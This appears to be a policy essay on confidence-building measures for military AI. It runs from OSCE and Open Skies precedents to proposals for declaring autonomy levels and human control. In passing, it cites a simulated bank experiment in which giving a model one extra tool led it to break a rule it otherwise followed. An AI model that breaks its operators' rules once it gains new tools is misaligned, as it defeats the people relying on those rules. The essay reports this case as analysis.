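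The other members met without Russia. The OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022) records that on 18 February Ukraine reported between 126,500 and 150,000 Russian troops near its border and in Crimea, with more than 1,800 tanks. At the same meeting, Carpenter's (2022) *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting* gave the American estimate of 169,000 to 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine. Moscow had announced that some units were going home, but Canada's delegation pointed to satellite images showing more arriving. Russia invaded on 24 February.

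Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia asked Belarus about Union Resolve, a joint exercise with Russia on Belarusian territory. Belarus came to the meetings, although in its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022) it denied that the procedure applied and maintained that the exercise was below the thresholds. Lithuania replied that a Belarusian general had said in public that almost the whole Belarusian army would take part, along with Russian units. According to the record of the OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), Belarus also acknowledged in writing that some of the Russian units on its territory were performing tasks outside the exercise. The Baltic states asked what those tasks were and got no adequate answer. Some of the Russian forces in Belarus later advanced on Kyiv.

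Latvia's delegate treated the silence as a warning rather than a failure of the mechanism, arguing that without concrete answers one had to conclude that Belarus and Russia had something to hide. A refusal should worry a neighbour more if the same state rarely refuses when it is not planning an attack.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 30% chance of an attack, and that a state planning one would refuse to answer 95% of the time. If a state that was only holding an exercise would refuse 10% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of an attack to about 80%. If it would refuse 60% of the time, out of secretiveness or pride, a refusal raises the chance only to about 40%.

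Russia was closer to the second case. According to the Armenian news site Mamul.am, it ignored a similar Ukrainian request in 2021 and insisted that it was not obliged to answer. No invasion followed that year. After years of evasion over exercises, its neighbours also expected little from Moscow. Its silence in 2022 was therefore a fairly weak warning, and the satellite images were a stronger one.

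Russia's written denial was probably worth more than its silence, because it put Russia on record with a false claim that nothing significant was going on, which any government with satellite images of the tanks could check. The mechanism still failed to get facts out of Russia, and the denial did not stop the invasion. With AI, other states would often have nothing to check a denial against.

### What remains in 2026

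Russia and NATO states now exchange very little under these agreements. In 2023 Russia refused to keep implementing the Vienna Document, and there is no public sign that it has resumed. Moscow complained at the time that the Netherlands had stopped sending it information about Dutch forces. The other members carried on. By February 2023, 50 states had submitted their annual data, four of them late, according to Arms Control Association figures cited by Mamul.am. Belarus officially put Zapad 2025 at roughly 13,000 troops, again close to the observation threshold.

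Russia also completed its withdrawal from the CFE treaty on 7 November 2023, and NATO's members suspended the treaty the same day. Zagorski reports that an additional motive for the suspension was that Belarus was still a party, so data that the United States shared with it could reach Moscow. In an exchange with many members, a state has to assume that its rival will see whatever it sends to any member. An exchange of AI declarations between only Washington and Beijing would avoid this problem, but a wider agreement would not.

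Missile launches are an exception, because the 1988 and 1989 notification agreements between Washington and Moscow are separate from the European arrangements.

### How an Open Skies flight worked

Under the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), which took effect in 2002, the host declared nothing about its forces. The other side flew over and looked. A flight went roughly like this:

1. The visiting state gave at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival. The host could insist on supplying the aircraft itself.
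2. On arrival, the host checked the covers on the sensors, which could only be opened from outside the aircraft, to make sure that nobody had used them on the way in.
3. The visitors handed over their route. The host had four hours to accept it or propose changes, but no change could put any point of its territory out of view.
4. The flight began at least 24 hours later. The host's own monitors were on board, normally two of them plus one for each sensor station.
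5. The recordings stayed on the aircraft until it landed. Both sides then sealed them, and each could have a copy. Any other member could ask for one too.

If the observed state supplied the aircraft, it had to fit sensors as good as the Open Skies Treaty permitted, so it could not limit observers to poor cameras. Each state had a quota of flights it had to accept, and it could fly no more than that number itself.

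The treaty permitted four kinds of sensor and capped the ground resolution of each, meaning the smallest distance between two objects at which the sensor can still show them as separate. The limit was 30 centimetres for photographic and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners, and three metres for radar. A camera captures finer detail from lower down, so the negotiators enforced the cap partly by setting a minimum height for each sensor. The aircraft could not carry equipment for collecting radio signals.

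A tank's hull is about seven metres long and three and a half wide. In a photograph with a resolution of 30 centimetres, it covers roughly 23 by 12 distinguishable points, enough to tell the tank from a lorry and to count a row of tanks. In the radar image, it covers about two points by one. The photograph would not show how thick the armour is or what the crew's screens display. The Congressional Research Service (2019) concluded that the equipment could collect basic information on forces and activities, but not detailed technical information.

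The timetable also let the host country hide some things. The host knew at least four days ahead that a flight was coming and at least one day ahead where it would go. The Congressional Research Service notes that this gave it time to suspend sensitive exercises. It could put a new missile in a shed, but it could hardly hide an airfield or several hundred parked tanks. Open Skies was therefore good at showing large things that could not be moved quickly, and these matter most in preparing an invasion.

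Open Skies imagery had an advantage over declarations because both governments held the same pictures. They could dispute what the pictures meant but not what the camera had recorded. States without their own satellites could also get the pictures.

### Disputes and withdrawals

The host could not forbid an area outright, but Russia still reduced what visitors saw. Litzenberger accuses it of artificially restricting flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, where it limited flights to 500 kilometres. Visitors could still see any given point there, but they needed more flights to cover the whole territory, and quotas limited the number of flights.

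Another dispute was over whether Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, counted as states. Aircraft had to stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any state outside the treaty. Russia recognised the two regions as independent states and applied the rule along their borders. Georgia and most other members considered them part of Georgia, a member of the treaty, and held that the rule did not apply.

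Changes in camera technology also caused disputes. In 2016 Russia asked to replace film with digital sensors on one of its aircraft, and some critics argued that this would let it gather more precise intelligence, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017). The 30-centimetre resolution limit still applied to the new cameras. But resolution is only one measure of what an image reveals, and digital images are much easier to process and combine than film.

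The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian violations, and its withdrawal took effect that November. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass images of its territory to the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021. Shared imagery had attracted smaller states to the treaty, but it had also become Russia's reason to distrust it. The remaining members can still fly over one another, but not over the United States or Russia, the two countries with the most to observe.

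### What would a resolution limit mean for software?

Open Skies could set its limits in centimetres because blurring a photograph removes detail in a predictable order. The markings on a tank disappear first, then the type of tank, and last any sign that something is parked there. An observer with a blurred picture still knows roughly what is on the ground.

Software has no such scale. Two deployment configurations can differ by one permission and behave very differently. In the simulated bank described earlier, adding one tool made a model break a rule it had always followed without the tool. A description that left out the tool would have hidden the most important fact about the system. Someone would have to choose in advance which differences must remain visible, with nothing like the physics of cameras to guide the choice. This is an argument for declaring a few well-chosen categories.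 Miotto has already proposed the Vienna Document as a model for measures on military AI.

The nearest equivalent to an Open Skies flight would be a supervised test. Visitors could give the system a number of simulated situations, and the host would show them only whether it acted, asked a person or refused. Each answer would reveal little, but a series of them could reveal a secret. Suppose a drone agent asks for approval whenever a target is closer to civilians than some secret distance. With ten well-chosen situations, a visitor could narrow that distance to about a thousandth of the possible range, because each answer halves what remains. Open Skies addressed a similar problem with repeated looks by barring aircraft from circling a single point or crossing their own path. A software test would need a strict limit on the number and variety of situations.

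The host would also have to show visitors the system it actually uses. A host could not move an airfield on four days' notice, but an operator can change an agent's permissions in seconds and restore them after the visitors leave.

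## Proposals to extend these exchanges to military AI

Software is hard to inspect because the host state can change it in seconds. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, avoids this problem by leaving software out of the proposed exchange. Other proposals would have states disclose test results or the rules their machines follow when they meet foreign forces.

### Disclosing the hardware

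Miotto's 2025 paper covers only AI built into weapons that the Vienna Document already lists, such as tanks, armoured vehicles and combat aircraft. Warships and nuclear command systems are not on that list, so he excludes them. He gives two reasons for not asking states to describe their software. An army has little reason to tell its enemies where its AI systems fail. Engineers are also unsure how to test such systems well enough to confirm that they work as intended, so a state could not reliably check another state's description.

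One of his examples is a reconnaissance drone with AI navigation that a state starts flying along its border. Miotto argues that the neighbours will care more about why the drone is there, and whether it signals a change in military posture, than about how well its software works. He would use three parts of the Vienna Document to answer them:

- In the defence-planning exchange, states would add their AI budgets, research spending, AI-equipped weapons and any new doctrine for using them. Senior officers and diplomats could then discuss the entries at a seminar that the OSCE already holds on military doctrine.
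- Under the rules on hazardous incidents, if the drone's navigation failed and it strayed into a rival's airspace, its owner would quickly explain this through a designated contact. States would also share the location, the type of system and what went wrong.
- At a demonstration, a state with a new armoured vehicle that plans its own route could show foreign officials how the vehicle adjusts its path and what older versions could not do. It would keep the algorithm and the training data to itself.

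All of this would be voluntary, because Miotto doesn't expect states to amend the Vienna Document soon. He leaves out foreign observers at exercises, which he thinks states would find too intrusive.

This is probably the easiest proposal to adopt, partly because it requires states to disclose so little about the AI. The neighbours would also want to know whether an operator can recall the drone and what it does if another aircraft comes close. Two drones that look identical could differ on both points. A demonstration might not show these differences either, since the host chooses the route.

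Exchanges organized around vehicles such as tanks and aircraft would entirely miss software that belongs to no particular vehicle, like the Pentagon's Agent Network, which gives commanders options. Miotto also treats military AI as a set of narrow programs for tasks such as image recognition and navigation. But Scout AI's Fury turned one plain-language objective into actions by several vehicles, and demonstrating any one of them would show little of how they work together.

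### Disclosing test results

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists the measures participants suggested. They included hotlines, system cards, watermarks on AI-generated content, joint exercises, and the sharing of incidents, datasets and tests.

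A system card is a document in which a developer describes what a system is for, what its limits are, and what happened when testers tried to make it misbehave. Readers don't need access to the model, so the developer can be fairly open without helping anyone copy it. The paper proposes that cards for military systems also cover the risk that operators will rely on them too much. Its example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that a 2021 UN report described as a lethal autonomous weapon used in Libya. That description was controversial, partly because outsiders find it hard to tell how much such a drone does without its operator.

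The paper also explains why a rival might not believe a card. Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests, and a government may want to exaggerate or play down what its model can do. Many cards also describe a base model that the developer trains further before release.

A year later, *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea of sharing tests by proposing that governments exchange the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and of evaluations, which measure its abilities and safety with questions and simulations. Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team at the time. The exchange could start among countries that had joined the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a 2023 American initiative. Governments could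 later test models together in private, much as diplomats now take part in war games. If they came to trust each other, they could exchange the test prompts themselves.

Test results are attractive to share because they describe what a model does without revealing much about how its developers built it. They could also make an excuse believable. Suppose a navy tells a rival in January that its patrol drones sometimes mistake fishing boats for warships. If one of the drones harasses a fishing boat in June, the rival has some reason to accept that it malfunctioned. But the rival also now knows that a crowd of fishing boats could distract the drones, and the navy cannot control how the rival uses that information.

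Shoker and her co-authors concede that tests give only a partial view, because there is time to try only a small part of what a large model can do. A bigger problem for an exchange about deployment is that the tests mostly cover the model alone, and the simulated-bank experiment showed how much a model's tools can change its behaviour.

### Disclosing how machines will behave

*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, was published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, mainly at sea and in the air. The idea builds on the fact that another ship's crew can see where an autonomous vessel goes, but not the code that steers it.

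One proposal for military AI is based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their ships and agreed to consult regularly. A version for autonomous systems would set rules for how they behave near foreign forces. States could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and keep a military communication line open for questions.

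Even without an agreement, a state could announce its own rule, for example that its autonomous ships will return fire. If every navy announced that its machines would never fire first, and kept its word, the machines would not start a battle. Rivals could check such a rule by watching the ships, which is an advantage over a system card. However, they could not see how a ship responds to fire until someone fired at it, and after a software update, years of good behaviour might not predict what the ship does next.

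Horowitz and Scharre also considered marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals to show how independently they operate. They compared this to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. But the pilot is showing the weapons themselves, whereas a navy could use a light that misrepresents a ship's autonomy. Horowitz and Scharre accepted that countries would need strong incentives to use the markings honestly, and warned that a signal others trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

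Horowitz and Scharre also suggested that states publish how they test military AI without publishing technical details of what it can do. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, encouraging other countries to carry them out while keeping its own private. The drawback is that a rival might learn to build weapons that work better. Horowitz and Scharre did not settle whether an enemy's reliable AI is more dangerous than its accident-prone AI. They offered all these measures as preliminary ideas for study and did not advocate any of them.

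None of these authors had one model with two jobs in mind, but the case brings out how differently their proposals would work. Suppose an army uses the same model to summarise reports and to task drones, and a rival receives whatever each proposal would supply:

| Proposal | What the rival learns about the drone-tasking agent | What it learns about the report summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Miotto's exchange of information on hardware | The drones exist, what they are for and roughly what they cost | Probably nothing, as there is no weapon to list |
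| Shoker and colleagues' exchange of test results | How the model performed | The same results |
| Horowitz and Scharre's rules of behaviour | What the drones do when they meet foreign forces | Nothing |
| A separate system card for each use | Its purpose, limits and risks | A different purpose, limits and risks |

Separate system cards would come closest to declaring a configuration, but they would also reveal the most, and Miotto says rival states are unlikely to adopt system cards. None of the four approaches combines his caution about secrets with a description of the use. A coarse declaration of autonomy, human control and tools would be an attempt to combine them.

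### The OSCE's cyber measures

The nearest precedent for software comes from cyber security. Between 2013 and 2016 the OSCE's members adopted sixteen voluntary confidence-building measures, ranging from exchanging information on cyber doctrines, strategies and policies to reporting vulnerabilities. The United States and Russia, both members, agreed to new measures even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

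The research on cyber measures that Miotto draws on suggests that rivals are likely to exchange doctrines and explain how they organise their cyber forces, but unlikely to let each other observe cyber exercises. Friendly states are more willing to allow this. A declaration that a system has "high" autonomy and "one approval before launch" would fall somewhere between a doctrine and an observed exercise, so this research gives only a rough idea of whether rivals would accept it.

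There is less evidence that states use the sixteen measures than that they adopted them. Miotto calls the OSCE a successful model but does not say how many doctrines states have exchanged or how many vulnerabilities they have reported. Vulnerability reporting deserves the most attention because the measures are voluntary, and a government that finds a flaw in widely used software may prefer to keep it for its own operations.

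Horowitz and Scharre are more pessimistic about cyber diplomacy in general. They report that governments could not agree on basic definitions, that some wanted to avoid limits on their actions, and that several competing talks on codes of conduct had not led to substantive success. An AI exchange could face the same problems. Shoker and her co-authors noted in 2024 that there is no agreed definition of autonomy, and suggested that early confidence-building measures could focus on finding one.

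### Does an exchange need trust first?

Miotto argues that states can negotiate such measures effectively only after rebuilding some trust, which Russia's war against Ukraine has eroded. Shoker and her co-authors instead think the measures suit distrustful rivals, because they are not legally binding, do not require approval by the U.S. Congress, and let a state withdraw in protest.

The early Cold War supports the position of Shoker's group, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, when they had little trust to build on. But a hotline works only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military declined a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. In the workshop proceedings from that year, some researchers thought the Chinese military saw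 transparency as a disadvantage that would make increasingly brazen behaviour seem normal. Another pointed to officers' fear of being blamed for a mistake. If either explanation is right, Chinese officers could be reluctant to report an AI accident even through a channel their government had agreed to.

Measures that survive can have modest effects. Several agreements between India and China on their disputed border did not prevent fighting there in 2020. But both sides generally avoided using firearms, in line with their 1996 and 2005 agreements, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably kept the number of deaths down. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued.

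Horowitz and Scharre raise the harder problem that a rule can become too dangerous to follow. Before the First World War, the law on capturing merchant ships assumed that warships could openly approach and stop them. A submarine that surfaced to do this exposed itself to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. States could likewise abandon a rule that autonomous drones must wait for a person's approval if waiting got the drones shot down. A peacetime declaration of how a system is configured is less vulnerable to this problem because the state can still change the configuration, but for the same reason a rival can infer less from it about how the state would use the system in a war.

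Wider forums have not solved these problems. According to the 2023 workshop proceedings, the UN talks on conventional weapons focus on weapons, which leaves out general-purpose AI that can still affect a conflict. China responded to the American declaration of 2023 with its own Global AI Initiative. OSCE members formally discussed military AI between 2019 and 2021, including whether to update the Vienna Document to cover it, but Miotto reports that the discussions have since moved to other settings, mostly among countries that already agree with one another.

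### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China had made official commitments on AI before. Shoker and colleagues noted in 2024 that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2023 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. A year later, according to Lonergan, the two countries agreed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The latest agreement came out of talks between economic officials. In September 2026, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and the American side proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI-related incidents that affect national security. Lonergan quotes Bessent as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency."

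Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue and an incident channel. They published almost the same text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but with a few differences:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
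| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text used "AI". The different names are probably harmless if both sides mean the same technology.

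The missing definition of "incident" matters more. Neither text mentions national security or the military, so it is unclear whether a drone that strays over a border would count, or only something like a cyberattack by a civilian model. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). New START, by contrast, specified which changes required a notification and how many days each side had to send it. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If that work leads to a separate channel, officers dealing with an AI accident might not know which one to use.

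In a speech on 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent described a wider agenda. He said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing these practices resembles Horowitz and Scharre's idea of openness about testing and carries the same risk of helping a rival build better systems. However, he was speaking about models that companies are about to release, whereas Horowitz and Scharre were writing about systems that armed forces use.

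Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets U.S. President Trump"), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, wrote that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". According to the report, Xi called for more communication on AI, precautions against its safety risks and continued human control. The report does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

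The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work. It is unclear whether the dialogue held its planned November session. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

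None of these agreements requires either country to disclose a deployment configuration. Washington and Beijing would use the incident channel after something had gone wrong, and they would share testing methods for models that had not yet been given a military task. If an American drone crossed into Chinese airspace, Beijing might receive a message calling it a malfunction, but it could not check that message against an earlier declaration of how much the drone could do without its operator.

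## Declaring a level of autonomy

Such a declaration would help Beijing only if both governments defined autonomy levels the same way. They currently classify even a simple, well-known weapon differently.

### One munition, different labels

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. A crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. It detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on any radar that matches. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack.

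In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, uses the Harpy to show how people and weapons divide the work. People decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, compile the library of radar signals and set how closely a signal must match it. The munition then collects signals and compares them with the library, which determines which radar it hits.

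The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The U.S. government (2020) told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that these definitions focus on whether people can rely on a weapon to select and engage targets. A Harpy that hunts for any hostile radar is therefore autonomous.

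In a 2018 working paper for the same talks, China defined lethal autonomous weapons much more narrowly. It listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, no person intervenes while it carries out its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that can exceed human expectations. A Harpy compares signals with a fixed library and learns nothing in flight, so it falls outside this definition. In a 2022 paper, China called weapons with these characteristics unacceptable. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous as long as people kept control and could suspend them at any time. A munition that its crew cannot call back would seem to fit neither group.

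The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted its own characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems by consensus, so this text is the best candidate for common ground between the United States, China and Russia. Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Paragraph 25 of the group's report covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A Harpy fits, since the radars it attacks usually have crews.

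The label can also depend on the mission. Suppose staff have located one air-defence battery and send a Harpy against it:

| Definition | Harpy hunting any hostile radar in an area | Harpy sent against one known battery |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. directive, 2023 | Autonomous | Arguable: staff chose the group of targets, but the munition could attack others |
| Chinese working paper, 2018 | Not a lethal autonomous weapon | Not a lethal autonomous weapon |
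| UN paragraph 25, 2026 | Lethal autonomous weapon | Arguable, for the same reason |

### The UN text and its loose ends

The experts spent part of their last session on cases like the known battery. Under paragraph 25, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people have only set the range or characteristics of its potential targets, but not if they have chosen a "specific group of targets". A transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows several delegations asking for "group of specific targets" instead. Bangladesh's delegate explained that the first wording could let a system pick individual targets within a broader category, whereas the second makes clear that a person has chosen each one. Ireland's delegate objected that the exception ignored time and distance, because an operator's assessment of the targets gets worse the longer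 a weapon operates. For example, a battery that staff located at dawn may have moved by noon.

The original word order stayed. The chair then stated, in a transcript published by the United Nations, that a particular formation identified by staff would be a specific group, but a class of targets from which the system chooses would not. The chair added that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. These two statements are hard to reconcile for a Harpy sent against a known battery, because staff have chosen the group but the munition can still hunt for targets by itself.

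The wording also changed during the talks. According to the Lieber Institute, the experts dropped "identify" from the text in May 2025 and restored it that December. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* still required the weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated", a phrase that the final version lacks. If two armies had based their annual declarations on whichever draft was current, their 2025 and 2026 entries might not have been comparable.

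The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not turn the definition into law. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives much the same account of the result.

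Two governments could begin a voluntary exchange without waiting for the instrument, since they can use a definition that does not bind them. Some governments would limit what they share. Türkiye, for example, joined the consensus on the understanding that paragraph 25 is only descriptive and that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. A government could declare a system's level of autonomy without sharing either.

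A dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing has also produced parallel glossaries of AI terms by American and Chinese experts. The glossaries would help a reader in Beijing see what an American official meant by a word, but they cannot give the two governments a common field in a declaration, because each would still fill it in by its own definition.

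### Why one number misleads

Even with agreed terms, a single autonomy level for a whole system would hide differences between its functions. A drone may navigate by itself but need a person to fire its weapon, so a rating of "high" would be accurate only for its navigation.

In NATO's targeting process, as Sari describes it, staff and software find objects of interest, build up a picture of them, check the intelligence, confirm that they are lawful targets, rank them and identify them again just before the attack. Each stage narrows the list. The Department of War's assurance that Agent Network does not select targets autonomously is therefore ambiguous. A network that offers commanders target options does not select targets if selecting means making the final choice, but it probably does some of the selecting if the word means narrowing the list.

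The level of autonomy can also change with a setting. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon, can learn what a type of target looks like before a strike and compare that with images from its camera. Its user decides in advance its policy on attacking secondary targets, so two air forces could own identical weapons that operate at different levels of autonomy. A software update could change the level overnight, without any visible change to the weapon.

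Scales for civilian AI agents handle some of this better, because they describe what people let an agent do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

| User's role | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Operator | Help when asked, while the user directs the work and makes the decisions |
| Collaborator | Plan and work alongside the user, who can take over at any time |
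| Consultant | Lead the work, but ask for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| Approver | Work alone, and return only for certain decisions, such as risky ones |
| Observer | Do everything, while the user watches and can switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, whereas the UN experts made capability the test. The difference is large for a language model with tools, because the model that summarises reports might be capable of tasking drones if somebody connected it to them. A test of what each configuration is allowed to do would separate the two, but a capability test would put them at the same level.

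The five roles still would not work as a military declaration. "Observer" assumes that the user can switch the agent off, which may be impossible once a munition is out of radio contact. The roles also describe the whole agent at once, which makes even the report summariser hard to place. An officer who asks for each summary is an operator. If the software works through new reports overnight and the officer signs off the batch in the morning, the officer is closer to an approver, although the model and its tools have not changed.

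### What should an entry count?

An AI exchange would need its own counterpart to New START's "warhead", and there are at least four candidates for the thing to count.

Weapon types, the basis of Miotto's proposal, are the easiest to check because satellites can detect many of them and they change slowly. But declarations based on weapon types would not cover software such as Agent Network, or distinguish between the many configurations that one type of drone can run.

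Software versions are closer to what determines behaviour, but reporting every new one would take a lot of paperwork. An army with 200 AI systems that updated each one every two weeks would have to send 5,200 notifications a year, or about 14 a day, more than twice the combined US and Russian rate under New START. Most of the updates would fix bugs or change a menu, and a rival could not tell which ones mattered.

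Counting by military unit would suit countries used to the Vienna Document. But a brigade may use dozens of systems, and a single entry for all of them would show only the most autonomous one. Listing each system would let an enemy see which brigade had the best equipment.

Declaring the level of autonomy for each mission is the most accurate choice, because the same munition, such as the Harpy, can have more or less freedom on different days. It is also the least acceptable, because a declaration before the mission would warn the enemy and one made afterwards would come too late to prevent a misunderstanding.

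The best compromise is probably to count configurations in service and record, for each, the most freedom its owner allows it in any mode. An update would require a notification only if it changed that maximum. Feng and colleagues suggest something similar for civilian agents, with certificates that set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run in a given environment. Declaring a maximum makes it unnecessary to list modes and missions, just as New START's bomber rule made it unnecessary to list bomb loads.

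Networks are harder to count. Sari points out that in a network of sensors, software and weapons, different parts may find, confirm and attack a target each time. The earlier phrase "functionally integrated" limited the definition to parts that a weapon needs in order to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery was excluded, because the battery can fire without the data. The chair thought the new phrase, "operating together", meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this and argues that it isn't always possible to say in advance which combination counts as the weapon. One state could then declare a network as one configuration, and another could declare the same network as fifty. The older test would be better for an exchange. States could count each weapon together with whatever it needs to choose and strike a target, and list shared targeting software separately.

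### A five-step scale for each function

A scale that two armies could fill in the same way should ask what a person has already fixed when the software acts. It could have five steps:

1. A person performs the function, and software at most displays information.
2. Software makes suggestions, and a person chooses each time.
3. Software acts on a particular object or task that a person has chosen.
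4. Software chooses for itself within a category, an area and a time limit that people have set.
5. Software can change the category, area or time limit.

The line between steps 3 and 4 follows the UN chair's distinction between a formation that staff have identified and a class from which the system chooses. The time limit at step 4 responds to Ireland's objection. Step 5 is close to China's worry about weapons that develop beyond what people expect.

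Each owner would declare a step for every function, or enter three dashes where a function did not apply, as in the New START database.

| Function | Targeting aid that offers options | Drone that needs a person to fire | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | --- | 4 | 4 |
| Finding possible targets | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Choosing a target | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Striking | --- | 1 | 4 |

If each owner declared only its system's highest step, all three would get a 4. The drone and the Harpy differ only in the last two rows, which a neighbour would care about most.

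The scale would also let governments describe a weapon without first settling what to call it. The Harpy's owner would enter a 4 for choosing targets whether or not it considered the Harpy a lethal autonomous weapon, so China could take part without giving up its narrow definition. The scale would not impose any form of control either. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that states should decide the form of control for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

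*Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) suggests one difficulty with the rows. It argues that people and machines share both identification and selection, so neither function is ever fully automated, and that a definition should rest on how they divide the work. The steps partly reflect this division, because they record what people have fixed beforehand. But two staffs could still disagree about where finding a target ends and choosing one begins. They would need worked examples in an annex, revised as the technology changed.

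A more serious objection is that the scale records what a system is permitted to do, which its owner can quickly change. Throughout peacetime, a state could truthfully declare a 2 for choosing targets, then switch to a 4 when war began and its rival most needed to know. Declaring what a system is able to do would avoid this, but then nearly every armed drone with a modern model on board might be a 4, and the field would no longer distinguish one system from another. New START had less of this problem because adding warheads to a missile took a crew, equipment and time.

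The states could declare two steps for each function, the one now in force and the highest one their forces have tested. Armies are probably reluctant to rely in combat on a mode they have never tried, so a rival that read "2 now, 4 tested" would know that the system could soon have more freedom. The second number could also reveal a wartime mode that a government wanted to keep secret, and that government would be tempted to omit the number.

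## Declaring how people control the system

Each step on the autonomy scale records what software may decide on its own. A neighbouring state that saw a 4 declared for striking would know that a drone can fire without asking anyone, but not whether someone is watching the drone and could call it off. The declaring state would have to give this information in the human-control field.

### Four arrangements

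Armies often use phrases such as "human in the loop" for arrangements that differ a great deal:

| Arrangement | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Says yes or no before every strike | A drone finds a truck and waits for permission to fire |
| Advance approval of a class of actions | Permits a kind of action beforehand, within limits | A commander lets a drone attack any tank in a valley until dusk |
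| Supervision with power to stop | Watches, and can halt the system | A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles unless an officer switches it off |
| No supervision during operation | Nothing, once the system is running | A crew launches a Harpy, which then hunts for radars |

An army can combine some of these forms of control. After approving the launch, the commander in the valley example could supervise the drone all afternoon or do something else. The entry suggested earlier for the drone agent, "One approval before launch", would be true in both cases. The field therefore needs one part for what a person approves beforehand and another for what a person can do once the system is running.

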